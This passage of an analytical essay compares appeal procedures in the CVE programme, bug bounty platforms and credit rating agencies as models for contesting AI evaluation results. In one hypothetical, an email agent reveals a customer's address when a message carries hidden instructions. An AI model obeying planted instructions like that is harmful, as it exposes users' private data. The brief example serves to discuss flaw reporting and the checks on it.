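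Beardsley's second suggestion, that CNAs conspire to suppress disputes, is mostly a joke. The counts can't rule it out, because they wouldn't include suppressed disputes. But an objector can appeal above the CNA or complain in public, and nearly 500 organisations, many of them competitors, would struggle to keep a conspiracy secret. Most rejections also have a more ordinary explanation. Of the 1,648 identifiers from 2025 that CNAs rejected, 1,545 had never become public records, typically because a CNA had reserved a number and then found a duplicate or decided there was no flaw.

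The third possibility is that most records are right. This is probably true of the many records that software makers issue about their own products, since a company that has just announced a flaw has little reason to deny it. The records most like an outside evaluation of an AI system are those that outsiders request against a maker's wishes. Disputes about these must be more common than the overall rate of one in 300, but Beardsley's figures do not separate the two groups, so they don't show how much more common.

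### A researcher's appeal against curl

Two years after curl became a CNA, a researcher used the same procedure against it. He had reported a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers any site whose name has one more part in front, such as `shop.example.com`. It should not cover an address that begins with a bare dot, such as `https://.example.com/`, but some versions of curl accepted it.

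The internet's naming system does not allow a name like that. For the bug to matter, someone would have to add the name to the victim's computer by hand, and curl would have to connect to it and reach an impostor with a suitable certificate. The curl project fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests to stop it from coming back. It then decided not to issue a record because it considered the risk even smaller than its lowest severity grade. A record would have led security teams to look for a problem that practically no user could have.

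The researcher escalated, and MITRE notified curl of the dispute on 10 February 2026. curl explained its decision and linked to the original public discussion. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and curl gave much the same answer each time. On 24 June MITRE, as Top-Level Root, agreed with curl and called its decision final.

The case took 134 days, although all the evidence was available on the first day. The 2022 policy would have allowed eight business days for a decision at this level, plus extensions. The delay did little harm to curl because no record existed in the meantime. It would have done much more harm to a company in Larch's position, with an adverse record already on the list.

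The decision also didn't settle whether a CNA may leave out real vulnerabilities that it considers trivial. curl had argued that the bug didn't deserve a record because it was so unlikely to hurt anyone. But the programme's definition of a vulnerability sets no minimum likelihood, so a very unlikely attack could still count. MITRE didn't have to resolve this because it quoted and accepted a different reason, that an attacker would already need privileges on the victim's computer.

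The rules that took effect in August 2026 partly resolve that question for flaws that are not yet public. If a software maker accepts that a vulnerability exists but declines to issue a record, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to issue one, without a formal dispute. The maker can still set its own threshold, but can't use it to keep an admitted flaw off the list.

### Software makers as judges in their own cases

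curl decided whether its own product deserved an adverse record, and the rules give every software maker that becomes a CNA the same first decision. The obvious objection is that the maker is judging its own case. A company could call a real flaw an ordinary bug to avoid embarrassment, and its customers wouldn't know what they had missed. Stenberg has been open about this advantage. Since becoming a CNA, his project no longer has to involve any outsider when it assesses a report.

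Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the maker decides first, but its decision isn't final. If a flaw is already public and the maker refuses to issue a record or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root must determine whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, have another CNA issue the record. If the flaw isn't yet public, the researcher can start a dispute. Under the rules, other CNAs should accept the maker's word that a vulnerability exists, but they have no matching instruction to accept its word that none does.

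This has worked against a maker at least once. In January 2026 the CVE Board reviewed a case in which a company that was its own CNA had denied that a reported issue was a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher, took the dispute to MITRE, and eventually published the record. The Board's minutes do not name either organisation. They also show that people had misunderstood the 72-hour limit, which in the Board's view starts when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. A maker can therefore delay a record for much longer than three days by taking its time over that determination.

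Makers also usually know their own code better than outsiders do, which is a practical reason to let them go first. The outsiders who issued CVE-2020-19909, unlike curl's developers, didn't know which conditions an attack on curl would need. A CNA that is independent of the maker isn't necessarily competent, as VulDB's three withdrawn dnsmasq records show.

These are reasonable answers as long as the appeal is a real check, and it is mildly reassuring that the two 2026 cases went opposite ways. But a researcher needs persistence to get that far, and may have to wait again after winning, because MITRE puts records it agrees to issue over a maker's objection in the same queue as all its other requests. In the curl case, MITRE repeated the project's reasoning in its written decision and added no technical analysis of its own, so the researcher could not tell how closely anyone had examined his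 argument.

A similar objection applies to MITRE, which is both a CNA of last resort and a Top-Level Root. When it issues a record about a small company's product, the company's first appeal therefore goes from one part of MITRE to another. The curl project was in this situation when it disputed CVE-2023-52071. Under the 2022 policy, only the Council of Roots could bring in a decision-maker from outside MITRE, and it could decline the case.

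## How are rejected reports appealed in bug bounty programmes?

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for finding security flaws in a company's products and reporting them privately. Many companies run theirs through a platform such as HackerOne, Intigriti or Immunefi, which collects the reports and often checks them. The company usually makes the final decision on a report, whereas the CVE rules let a researcher appeal when a software maker denies a flaw in its own product.

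### Triage

Suppose Larch offers a bounty, and somebody reports that its email agent reveals a customer's address when a message contains hidden instructions. A triager, who may work for Larch or for the bounty platform, then checks whether the programme covers the agent, tries to reproduce the leak and judges how serious it is.

If the leak is real, Larch fixes it, pays the finder and closes the report as "resolved". A report is a "duplicate" if someone has already reported the flaw, "informative" if it contains something useful but calls for no action, and "not applicable" if it shows no reproducible security problem. Spam has its own category.

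A finder whose report is rejected can lose reputation as well as the reward. On HackerOne, a resolved report adds seven points to the finder's reputation, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Reviewers' Lens*. An informative report adds nothing, one marked not applicable takes away five points, and spam takes away ten. A finder's average per report, called signal, can determine which programmes they may report to. Node.js accepts HackerOne reports only from people with a signal of at least 1.0, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*.

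A bug bounty programme reverses the roles in an AI evaluation. The finder makes an adverse finding, as Weir did, but Larch decides whether it is right, so the finder has to appeal. Bounty appeals therefore correct wrongful passes, which developers have little reason to dispute but finders do, because their payment depends on the result.

### The platforms' rules

| Procedure | Who can use it | Time limits | Who decides | What a successful finder gets |
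|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne mediation | Finders with a signal above zero; companies, over misconduct | Closes to reports after three months; company has three business days to try to settle | The company, after HackerOne's recommendation | A changed result or reward, if the company agrees |
| Intigriti mediation | Finders and companies | Closes to reports after three months; first decision within 30 days | A mediator from outside the triage team, but the company has the final say on severity | An offer from the company, or up to €1,000 from Intigriti |
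| Immunefi mediation | Finders and companies | First contact within 72 hours, excluding weekends | The company, after an assessment by Immunefi's triagers | The recommended reward, or freedom to publish once the company has fixed the flaw |
| Immunefi arbitration | Either side, if the company has opted in | Typically weeks or months | An outside arbitrator | A binding award |

The signal requirement in HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* hurts newcomers most. If a triager wrongly marks someone's first report as not applicable, that person's signal becomes negative, and they can no longer contest the decision. The rule spares mediators many hopeless requests, but it excludes the people whose reports a triager is most likely to doubt.

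HackerOne's mediators can question a company's decision, recommend a different one and take the case to more senior staff. According to *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, HackerOne's guide for companies, mediators can also have the platform's triagers change a report. Neither guide mentions a power to overrule the company. If HackerOne believes a company has treated a finder badly, it can pay the finder from its Make It Right Fund, but HackerOne decides which cases qualify.

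Intigriti puts more pressure on companies. As Inti explains in *Mediation and compensation process*, the mediator can't be a former employee of the company or an acquaintance of the person who requested mediation. If the mediator sides with the finder, the company has 30 days to make a suitable offer. If it doesn't, Intigriti pays the finder itself, up to a limit that ranges from €100 for a minor flaw to €1,000 for an exceptional one. A company that loses more than five such cases in a year may be suspended from the platform. If neither side clearly wins, the finder gets a €75 merchandise voucher.

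Those payments compensate the finder but don't correct the verdict. If Larch ignored the mediator, the finder would be paid while Larch's customers kept using a leaky agent. An AI developer that won an appeal would need the verdict corrected, because a payment from Weir would be of little use while the "Fail" label stayed up.

Immunefi serves cryptocurrency projects, where one flaw can expose millions of dollars. Its triagers assess the report and send both sides their recommendation at the same time, so the company can't read it first and ask for changes. Immunefi calls the recommendation non-binding, but may remove a company that breaks its own bounty terms, for example by paying for a critical flaw at the rate for a less serious one. If a company rejects the recommendation, the finder may publish the report once the company has fixed the flaw.

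That condition protects users from thieves, but it also means that a finder can't use the right to publish if the company denies the flaw and doesn't fix it. The company doesn't have to pay either, because Immunefi's companies owe a reward only if they choose to fix the flaw. Intigriti also doesn't recommend a reward unless the code changes. A fix is good evidence that a report was worth something, since few companies rewrite code in response to a worthless one. It would be weaker evidence in AI, because retraining a model for some other reason can also remove a flaw.

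Only Immunefi's arbitration sends the decision to an outsider who can bind the company. Since January 2025, if mediation fails, either side has been able to take the dispute to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation, whose arbitrators can appoint technical experts. Immunefi advertises that the result is enforceable in 172 countries. Fees start at £7,500, partly to discourage frivolous claims. Such fees make sense in cryptocurrency, where a reward can reach about 10 per cent of the money at risk, according to Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025), but not for a finder whom Larch owed £500.

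The company must also have opted in, which Immunefi encourages by giving participants a badge and a prominent place in its listings. Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches blockchain expedited arbitration rules* (2025) points out that the chamber's rules refer to Immunefi's platform without explaining its precise status. This omission is awkward because the scheme's main attraction is its independence.

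### Complaints about mediation

Finders' main complaint is that the platforms work for the companies. In 2022, several of them criticised HackerOne in TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*. Tommy DeVoss, one of the platform's highest earners, had not used mediation for three or four years because it never produced a result. Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, thought the word "mediation" was misleading because a platform was unlikely to stand up to its own customers.

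HackerOne replied that it had decided 74 per cent of that year's "valid mediation requests" in favour of the finder. This is not an overturn rate, because it leaves out requests that HackerOne considered invalid and counts any outcome that met industry standards as a success, including payment within a reasonable time. A finder who finally received an overdue payment could therefore count as a success. HackerOne also said that it had hired more mediators, and DeVoss, who had met them that summer, agreed that they were making progress.

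A bounty platform's customer is the company resisting the appeal, so finders worry that too few appeals succeed. When a developer pays its AI evaluator, the customer is the one appealing, so any bias would favour the developer and outsiders should worry that too many appeals succeed.

Finders can also lose out when a company changes its rules. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *AMD denies researcher $10,000 bug bounty reward* that AMD had refused to pay for a critical flaw and had retroactively updated its disclosure rules. HackerOne lets finders request mediation over a similar change, when a company removes a website from its programme after someone reports a flaw in it.

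Ayoub (2026), in *How to appeal a bug bounty submission*, warns Intigriti's users that posting any part of a report outside the platform breaks its code of conduct and can get them banned from the programme. Secrecy is sensible while attackers could still exploit a flaw, but the rule also covers reports that a company has dismissed as harmless. A finder whose report is dismissed this way has less freedom than DeepSeek, which could have answered CAISI in public.

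### The study of invalid reports

DeVoss told TechTarget that HackerOne helped him with problems because of who he was. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a finder's standing also affects triage. They collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne users and companies had made public. Companies had accepted 8,542 of these and rejected 1,400.

They first asked language models to predict the decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 91 per cent of the accepted reports in a test sample but only 28 per cent of the rejected ones. Its overall accuracy was 82 per cent, lower than the 86 per cent that a program would have scored by accepting every report. DeepSeek's model recognised 44 per cent of the rejected reports but was less accurate overall. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on HackerOne reports was the most accurate, at 88 per cent, but it too missed more than half of the rejected reports.

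GPT-5 was much better at identifying rejected reports when it could see similar past reports and an explanation of why companies had rejected some of them. For reports about leaked information, the share of rejections it caught rose from 29 to 86 per cent. Even then, companies had accepted about four in ten of the reports it marked invalid, so a platform that let it close reports unsupervised would have turned away many finders whom companies had been willing to credit.

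Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports that described nearly the same flaw but had different outcomes. The finder with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs and the worse one in 66. In the other 38, the two had equal reputations. Among reports that the researchers' own trained model had rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59 per cent of those from finders with above-median reputations, but only 31 per cent of those from finders below the median.

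Favouritism is one explanation, but experienced finders may also provide better evidence, some of it in videos that the model couldn't watch. A good reputation is also partly the result of having reports accepted. Near-identical reports can also deserve different outcomes in different programmes. In the paper's main example, two people reported that an attacker could trick visitors into clicking hidden buttons. Palo Alto Software accepted the report about its app, from a finder with 8,342 points. Kubernetes, an open-source project, rejected the one about its website, from a finder with 44 points, because no sensitive action was possible there, which seems a good enough reason for the difference.

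The study can't show who was right in any of these cases, because it treats the companies' decisions as correct. Still, a gap of 28 points is large enough to justify the small effort of hiding the finder's name until the triager has decided. Someone reviewing a disputed AI transcript could likewise work without knowing which developer's model produced it.

### Floods of AI-written reports

Triage works only if reports arrive no faster than people can check them. According to Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. In 2025, worthless AI-written reports overwhelmed it. LWN describes how Stenberg tried to stop them. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. curl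 ended its bounty on 31 January 2026.

The reports then improved, but there were more of them. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that about 15 or 16 per cent were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI reports, while the number of reports had doubled since 2025. According to a post that Willison quoted, curl was getting more than one report a day by May. Removing the reward may have put off some of the worst reporters. But developers of Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain most of it.

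Good reports are harder to handle than obvious junk, because someone has to investigate each one. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) recounts a talk about Microsoft's queue, which had grown tenfold to around 10,000 reports a month. The share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42 per cent to 24 per cent. But an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so those reports still take around 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 people.

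Several companies responded by restricting who could submit reports, or how many. Apple limited the number of reports a finder could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google stopped taking reports about product flaws through its open-source bounty and blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Google stopped paying for tails*).

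Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, accepts such limits only as a stopgap. He argues that a wrongly accepted report takes up an hour of the company's time, while a wrongly rejected one leaves a flaw unfixed and discourages a good finder from reporting again. The limits also affect newcomers. Since February, people with no signal have been unable to report to Node.js through HackerOne and have to contact its security team through a chat service.

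HackerOne has automated part of its report review. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), it received 130 per cent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI agents now process nearly half of them, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. If the finder comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it.

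This is a good safeguard because it takes the finder almost no effort and, unlike mediation, has no stated signal requirement. But the person who reviews the closure may be the first human to read the report, so the finder has used up an objection to get a human reading that every report once got automatically. Lee doesn't say what share of closures people reverse, which would be the best check on the agents.

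Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can comment while the maintainers assess the report. Stenberg promises to reconsider a decision if someone makes a convincing case against it. Attackers can read public reports before a fix is ready, so curl still handles serious flaws in private.

On 5 November, an automated service from Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of claimed vulnerabilities in its code. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and found no bug in three. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw that the report described. curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the reports a few months earlier. Because the reports and decisions are public, an outsider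 who thinks the threshold is now too high can point to a particular case.

### Flaw reports for AI

Most AI developers that run bug bounties limit them to security. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may therefore have nowhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others, including Ellis, proposes that AI developers adopt the reporting practices of software security.

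Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Someone who found a flaw would fill in a standard form giving the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the form should also state how often the bad answers appear. Developers would offer "flaw bounties" that covered safety as well as security, and promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. Since several models often share a flaw, a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company. It would also decide when sensitive reports became public and handle requests for more time.

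The summary doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement about whether a flaw is real. Suppose a finder reports that Alder's model gave dangerous medical advice in 12 of 200 conversations, and Alder repeats the test and finds only three. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The two sides may have tested different versions of the model or graded the answers differently. The details on the form would help a third party rerun the test and find out.

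Suppose both sides accept the figure of three in 200, but Alder considers it an excellent result and the finder considers it a danger to patients. The form names the policy that the model broke, but a policy that only forbids dangerous advice doesn't specify how many failures are too many. If Alder decides, the finder is in the same position as a bounty hunter facing a company that won't change its decision. If the center decides, it will need medical experts and enough access to test Alder's model, which is much more work than forwarding reports.

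Alder might want an appeal too. A company that rejects a bounty report can usually expect it to stay private, but the center would eventually publish its report. If the report was wrong, Alder would be disputing a public finding about its product, much as curl did with its CVE records.

The center would have one advantage over a bounty platform in judging such disputes, because it would send the same report to several developers and could compare their answers. If three of them fixed the flaw and only Alder called it harmless, the center could ask Alder what made its model different.

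## How do borrowers appeal their credit ratings?

A company or government that disagrees with its credit rating can ask the rating agency to change it. The borrower is usually also the agency's paying customer, as a developer is when it hires its own AI evaluator.

### What an agency does, and who pays

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. On the usual scale, AAA is the best grade, BBB- or higher is investment grade, and D means the borrower has defaulted. According to IOSCO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a consultation report from the international association of securities regulators, borrowers need ratings to raise money, investors use them to judge risk, and some laws refer to them. Many funds can hold only investment-grade debt, so a one-notch downgrade from BBB- to BB+ can shut a borrower out of part of the market.

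Suppose a company called Rowan wants to borrow £100 million by selling bonds. It hires a rating agency and hands over its accounts and forecasts. An analyst studies them, meets Rowan's managers and recommends a rating to a committee, which votes. If the committee chooses BB+ instead of BBB-, and investors then demand 6 per cent interest instead of 5, Rowan pays an extra £1 million a year.

The committee is meant to stop Rowan from getting a better grade by winning over one analyst. The *Operational Circular for Credit Rating Agencies* (2023), from India's securities regulator, SEBI, also bars an agency's chief executive from sitting on its rating committees and analysts from negotiating fees with the companies they rate. The agency must keep signed minutes of every case.

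Until about 1970, American rating agencies sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. Then they began to charge borrowers. One reason usually given is that photocopiers let many investors share a manual that only one had bought. When borrowers pay, everyone can read the ratings for free, but the agency has a reason to please the company it is judging. Agencies also issue some ratings that the borrower neither requested nor paid for, called unsolicited ratings.

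### Correcting facts before publication

A borrower may have the right to correct facts before the agency publishes, and a separate right to ask the agency to reconsider its judgement.

EU law gives borrowers a chance to point out factual errors before an agency publishes their rating. According to the online rulebook of the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises rating agencies in the EU, the agency must inform the borrower of the rating and its main grounds at least a full working day before publication, during the borrower's working hours.

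ESMA's *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023) interprets a full working day as at least 24 hours. If a notice arrives outside working hours, the 24 hours start when the borrower's office next opens. An agency that emails Rowan at eight on a Friday evening therefore can't publish until Tuesday morning, unless Rowan replies sooner that it has found no errors.

Rowan could use that day to show that the agency had counted a £20 million loan that Rowan had repaid in March. It would have no right to use the day to argue that the agency was too pessimistic about Rowan's industry. The rule also doesn't require the agency to delay the rating until the two sides agree about the loan. But the published rating must state whether the agency showed it to the borrower and amended it afterwards, so investors at least learn that something changed.

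The minimum notice used to be 12 hours, and the law did not mention working hours. In July 2016 ESMA fined the agency Fitch €1.38 million for several negligent breaches of the rules, including publishing a downgrade of Slovenia in 2012 without giving it the full 12 hours' notice. The fine also covered weak internal controls and leaks by senior analysts, who had passed information about forthcoming government ratings to people at Fitch's parent companies. ESMA did not rule on whether Slovenia had deserved the downgrade.

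The leaks help explain why the notice period is so short. News of a downgrade moves bond prices, so anyone who hears it early can profit from it. EU rules forbid an agency's staff from revealing a possible future rating to anyone outside the agency except the borrower and parties related to it, but each extra day of notice gives the news more time to leak.

### A $2 trillion correction

The best-known correction of a draft credit rating changed the figures behind it but not the rating itself. In early August 2011, the US Congress passed a law meant to reduce deficits by about $2.1 trillion over ten years. On the afternoon of Friday 5 August, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) told the US Treasury that it was about to lower the country's rating from AAA to AA+.

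Treasury officials found a mistake in S&P's draft within hours. Congress's budget office had measured the savings against a forecast in which the spending that Congress sets each year grew with inflation. S&P had subtracted them from a forecast in which that spending grew as fast as the whole economy, about twice as quickly. As a result, the draft's projection of government debt in 2021 was about $2 trillion too high, at 93 per cent of annual output instead of 85 per cent.

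S&P corrected the figures and published the downgrade that evening. The next day John Bellows, a senior Treasury official, complained that S&P had replaced an economic reason for its decision with a political one. S&P called the mistake a change of assumption and replied that the correction made little difference in the near term, since debt in 2015 would be 79 per cent of output instead of 81. Its main concerns were that debt was still rising and that politicians seemed unwilling to deal with it.

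S&P had a better case than the Treasury acknowledged. It had put the rating under review in July, partly because of the political deadlock over the budget, so that concern predated the dispute. Even the corrected figures showed debt rising from 74 per cent of output in 2011 to 85 per cent in 2021. But S&P admitted a $2 trillion mistake on the Friday afternoon and published the same grade that evening, which gave the Treasury little reason to believe it had reconsidered. S&P could have waited over the weekend and explained which of its reasons would have justified the downgrade on their own.

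Larch, the company whose email agent failed Weir's test, could tell more easily than a borrower whether a correction like this would change its result. Weir's pass mark is a number, so once the two sides agree on which items to delete or re-mark, anyone can recalculate the score and compare it with the pass mark. A rating committee weighs debt against politics without a fixed formula, so an outsider can't work out what it would have decided with the right figures.

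S&P's firmness is not evidence that agencies can resist pressure from paying customers, because its rating of the United States was unsolicited.

### Asking the agency to reconsider

Rowan has to rely mainly on the agency's own policy to challenge the committee's judgement. Agencies call this process an appeal, but it is closer to a reconsideration because many of the same people may decide it.

Under a policy updated in January 2026, Capital Intelligence Ratings, an agency based in Cyprus, lets a borrower appeal before its rating comes out, whether or not it asked to be rated. The borrower normally has five business days to send its evidence, or one if the review is urgent. The committee will generally reconsider if the borrower provides important new information, or clear evidence that the committee missed or misinterpreted something significant. It would probably reconsider if Rowan had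 just signed a large contract, but probably not if Rowan sent a longer letter about the strength of its industry.

The analyst on the case and the committee's chairman decide whether the appeal meets that test. If it does, the committee meets again, and at least one senior analyst who took no part the first time should join if possible. If the members disagree, the chairman's opinion prevails. The chairman of the original committee can therefore help decide whether to reopen the case and then settle any disagreement about the result. No further appeal is possible.

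Requiring new evidence prevents a borrower from simply arguing until the agency gives in. But it can exclude a borrower that accepts the facts and thinks the committee drew an unreasonable conclusion from them. The *Policy for Appeal by Issuers/Borrowers* of Infomerics, an Indian agency, also allows appeals based on a new perspective on information the agency already has, or on any significant development since the rating.

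Acuite, another Indian agency, considers only one appeal request per rating and rejects any that are late or incomplete, according to its *Policy for Appeal*. The one-request limit encourages borrowers to submit their best evidence at once, but a company that finds decisive evidence after appealing may have to wait for the next regular review.

Deadlines matter because the borrower keeps its old rating, or has none, while the agency reconsiders. If the committee has voted to lower Rowan's BBB- rating, investors who buy Rowan's bonds during the appeal are relying on a rating the agency no longer believes is right. Capital Intelligence Ratings rejects appeals meant only to delay a rating, particularly a downgrade, unless the borrower provides proper documents.

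When an appeal changes a public rating, Capital Intelligence Ratings discloses this in the announcement and the report. Its policy contains no promise to disclose failed appeals. An investor could use the announcements to count the borrowers that won, but would not know how many had appealed.

### India's stricter rules

India gives rating agencies less discretion over appeals. In 2016 its securities regulator, SEBI, told every agency to publish an appeals policy. In 2018 a SEBI circular also required a review committee to decide appeals, with a majority of independent members who had no financial relationship with the agency or any of its employees. The legal database TaxTMI carries extracts from the circular under the title *Enhanced Disclosure and Transparency Norms for Credit Rating Agencies*.

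SEBI later relaxed this requirement. By January 2023, its rules required a committee on which most members had not taken part in the original decision and at least a third were independent. A committee of six could therefore include two people who had voted for the original rating, and four of its members could be the agency's own staff.

The later rule protects less against pressure from the agency's management but may produce better-informed decisions. Someone with no financial tie to any agency employee is unlikely to be a working rating analyst, whereas new members from inside the agency know its methods. They also have no earlier vote of their own to defend, but they still have a reason to protect their colleagues. SEBI has since gathered its rules into its *Master Circular for Credit Rating Agencies* (2025).

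The timetable depends on whether the rating is new. For a first rating, the 2023 circular requires the agency to tell the borrower the result within two working days of the committee meeting. The borrower then has five working days to accept it or appeal. Infomerics decides such appeals within 15 days.

Reviews of existing ratings move faster. SEBI's *Measures for Ease of Doing Business for Credit Rating Agencies (CRAs)* (2024) requires the agency to tell the borrower the result within one working day of the meeting. The borrower must appeal within three working days of the meeting, and the agency must publish within seven. If Rowan heard the result after one day and appealed on the last day, it would have two working days to prepare, and the agency would have four to reassemble a committee and decide. Under these deadlines, an outdated rating can't stay in place for long, but the agency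 may give a complicated appeal little attention.

A borrower can't hide a first rating by refusing to accept it. If Rowan hasn't accepted the rating within a month of hearing about it, the agency must list it on its website as "non-accepted" for 12 months. The entry shows the grade, whether Rowan later asked for a review, whether the agency granted one, and any rating that Rowan eventually accepted. Readers can therefore see, for example, that a company the agency now rates BBB- once turned down a BB+ from it.

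### How often borrowers win

Indian agencies also have to publish how many ratings borrowers appealed and how many of those the agency revised. Readers can calculate an overturn rate from these figures, which the CVE programme and the bounty platforms do not provide. The numbers below come from three editions of Acuite's *Half-Yearly Rating Summary Sheet*, one from 2021 and two from 2022, which cover the half-years to March and September. The last column is calculated from them.

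| Half-year | Securities appealed | Securities revised | Other debt appealed | Other debt revised | Share of all appealed ratings revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2021 | 12 | 0 | 29 | 1 | 2% |
| October 2021 to March 2022 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| April to September 2022 | 24 | 0 | 82 | 24 | 23% |

Over the 18 months, borrowers appealed 173 ratings and Acuite revised 25, or 14 per cent. It made one of those revisions in the first year and 24 in the next six months, and doesn't explain the increase. One company can have several ratings, so a few borrowers could account for all 24. None of the 39 appealed ratings of securities, such as bonds, changed.

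The overturn rate also depends on whether one counts ratings or the amount of debt they cover. Acuite revised only one rating between April and September 2021, an overturn rate of 3 per cent by number. That rating covered about 104 billion rupees of debt, or 65 per cent of the non-securities debt under appeal in that period.

These figures cover only reviews of existing ratings, so they leave out borrowers that appealed their first rating. Some of the published numbers also look wrong. The report for the half-year to September 2022 lists 12 defaults on debt other than securities, but its breakdown shows 19 from one group and 11 from another. The 19 and the amount of debt beside it match the previous report exactly, so somebody probably forgot to update the row.

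A similar slip may explain the highest success rate that Acuite has reported. Acuite's *Half-Yearly Rating Summary Sheet* (2021) shows ten appealed ratings of securities in the half-year to March 2021, and the agency revised seven of them. But the row for investment-grade companies that defaulted shows the same number, seven, and the same amount of debt. The same seven ratings may belong in both rows, but a copying mistake seems more likely. Acuite has kept publishing these reports, and its index of them, *Half-Yearly Rating Summary Sheet (Annexure 20)*, runs to March 2026.

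No European or American regulator appears to publish a comparable count. The EU requires agencies to disclose default rates every six months and a list of fees every year, but its list of regular disclosures doesn't include appeals. Somebody could count the EU ratings marked as changed after the borrower saw the draft. That count would include corrected typing errors as well as new grades, and leave out borrowers that objected without getting a change.

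### Payment and rating shopping

Overturn rates don't show whether a borrower's fees help it win an appeal. Most research on these fees is about the ratings themselves, and much of it covers "rating shopping", in which a borrower asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes only the best one.

Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate Rowan independently, and each is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high. Each agency is right on average, but the chance that at least one rates Rowan too high is 19 in 27, while the chance that all three rate it too low is only 1 in 27. If Rowan always publishes the highest rating, its published rating will be two-thirds of a notch too high on average. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) makes this argument formally and adds that shopping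 gets worse as debts become more complicated, because the agencies then disagree more.

Agencies may also raise their ratings to attract customers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P in the early 1970s, when Moody's had begun charging borrowers but S&P still charged investors. During that period, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was larger for bonds likely to bring in higher fees. Since both agencies were rating the same bonds, differences between their customers can't explain the gap.

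Griffin and Tang examined a later period in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). A CDO, or collateralised debt obligation, is a bundle of loans and bonds that a bank divides into layers, the safest of which is meant to merit a AAA rating. For 916 CDOs, they compared the size of the AAA layer that a leading rating agency's own model supported with the size the agency approved, which was often larger. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades. If the agency's staff had been correcting for something the model missed, the adjusted CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

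In a further study of CDOs, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tried to separate shopping from agencies' efforts to match their rivals. They found that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one. If shopping were the main problem, the layers with one rating should have been riskier, since the bank may have hidden a worse opinion from another agency. An agency also tended to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's method was more lenient, which suggests that competition for customers influenced the ratings.

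These studies are good evidence that payment can inflate ratings, especially of complicated products before the 2008 financial crisis, but they aren't evidence that borrowers get higher ratings by appealing. A bank that can take its next deal to a rival agency doesn't need to file a formal appeal, and an agency that wants to please the bank can do so before the committee votes.

Regulators have tried to make it visible when borrowers shop for ratings. In the EU, an agency must disclose every company or debt submitted to it for a first review or preliminary rating, even if the borrower then hires another agency. SEBI, India's securities regulator, forbids agencies from giving informal ratings without a written contract, because some had done so and then left the results off their websites. SEBI also limits a borrower's ability to drop an agency whose rating it dislikes. If a bond has only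 one rating, the agency generally can't withdraw it until the agency has rated the bond for five years or half the bond's life, whichever is longer, and the borrower has another rating available.

EU rules bar agencies from charging more for a higher grade and require them to name any customer that provides over 5 per cent of their revenue. An agency could also give a company a harsh unsolicited rating in the hope that it would pay for a full review. SEBI makes agencies list the companies they gave unsolicited ratings in the past three years and name those that have since become customers.

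### Changes inside the committee

The agency's record of why a committee changed its mind would be the best place to look for improper influence on an appeal. In July 2008, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on how Fitch, Moody's and S&P had rated CDOs and other mortgage-based products. According to IOSCO's summary, the agencies had not always recorded why they departed from their models, why a committee acted as it did, or even who took part in important steps. The SEC staff also found problems in how the agencies managed conflicts of interest.

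Because of those gaps, an examiner could not tell whether the committee in an undocumented case had received better evidence or given in to a complaint, though the gaps don't prove that anyone changed a rating to please a customer. An examiner can tell more easily if the agency writes down the borrower's reasons for appealing and its own answer. Capital Intelligence Ratings requires its analyst to do this in a memorandum before the committee meets again.

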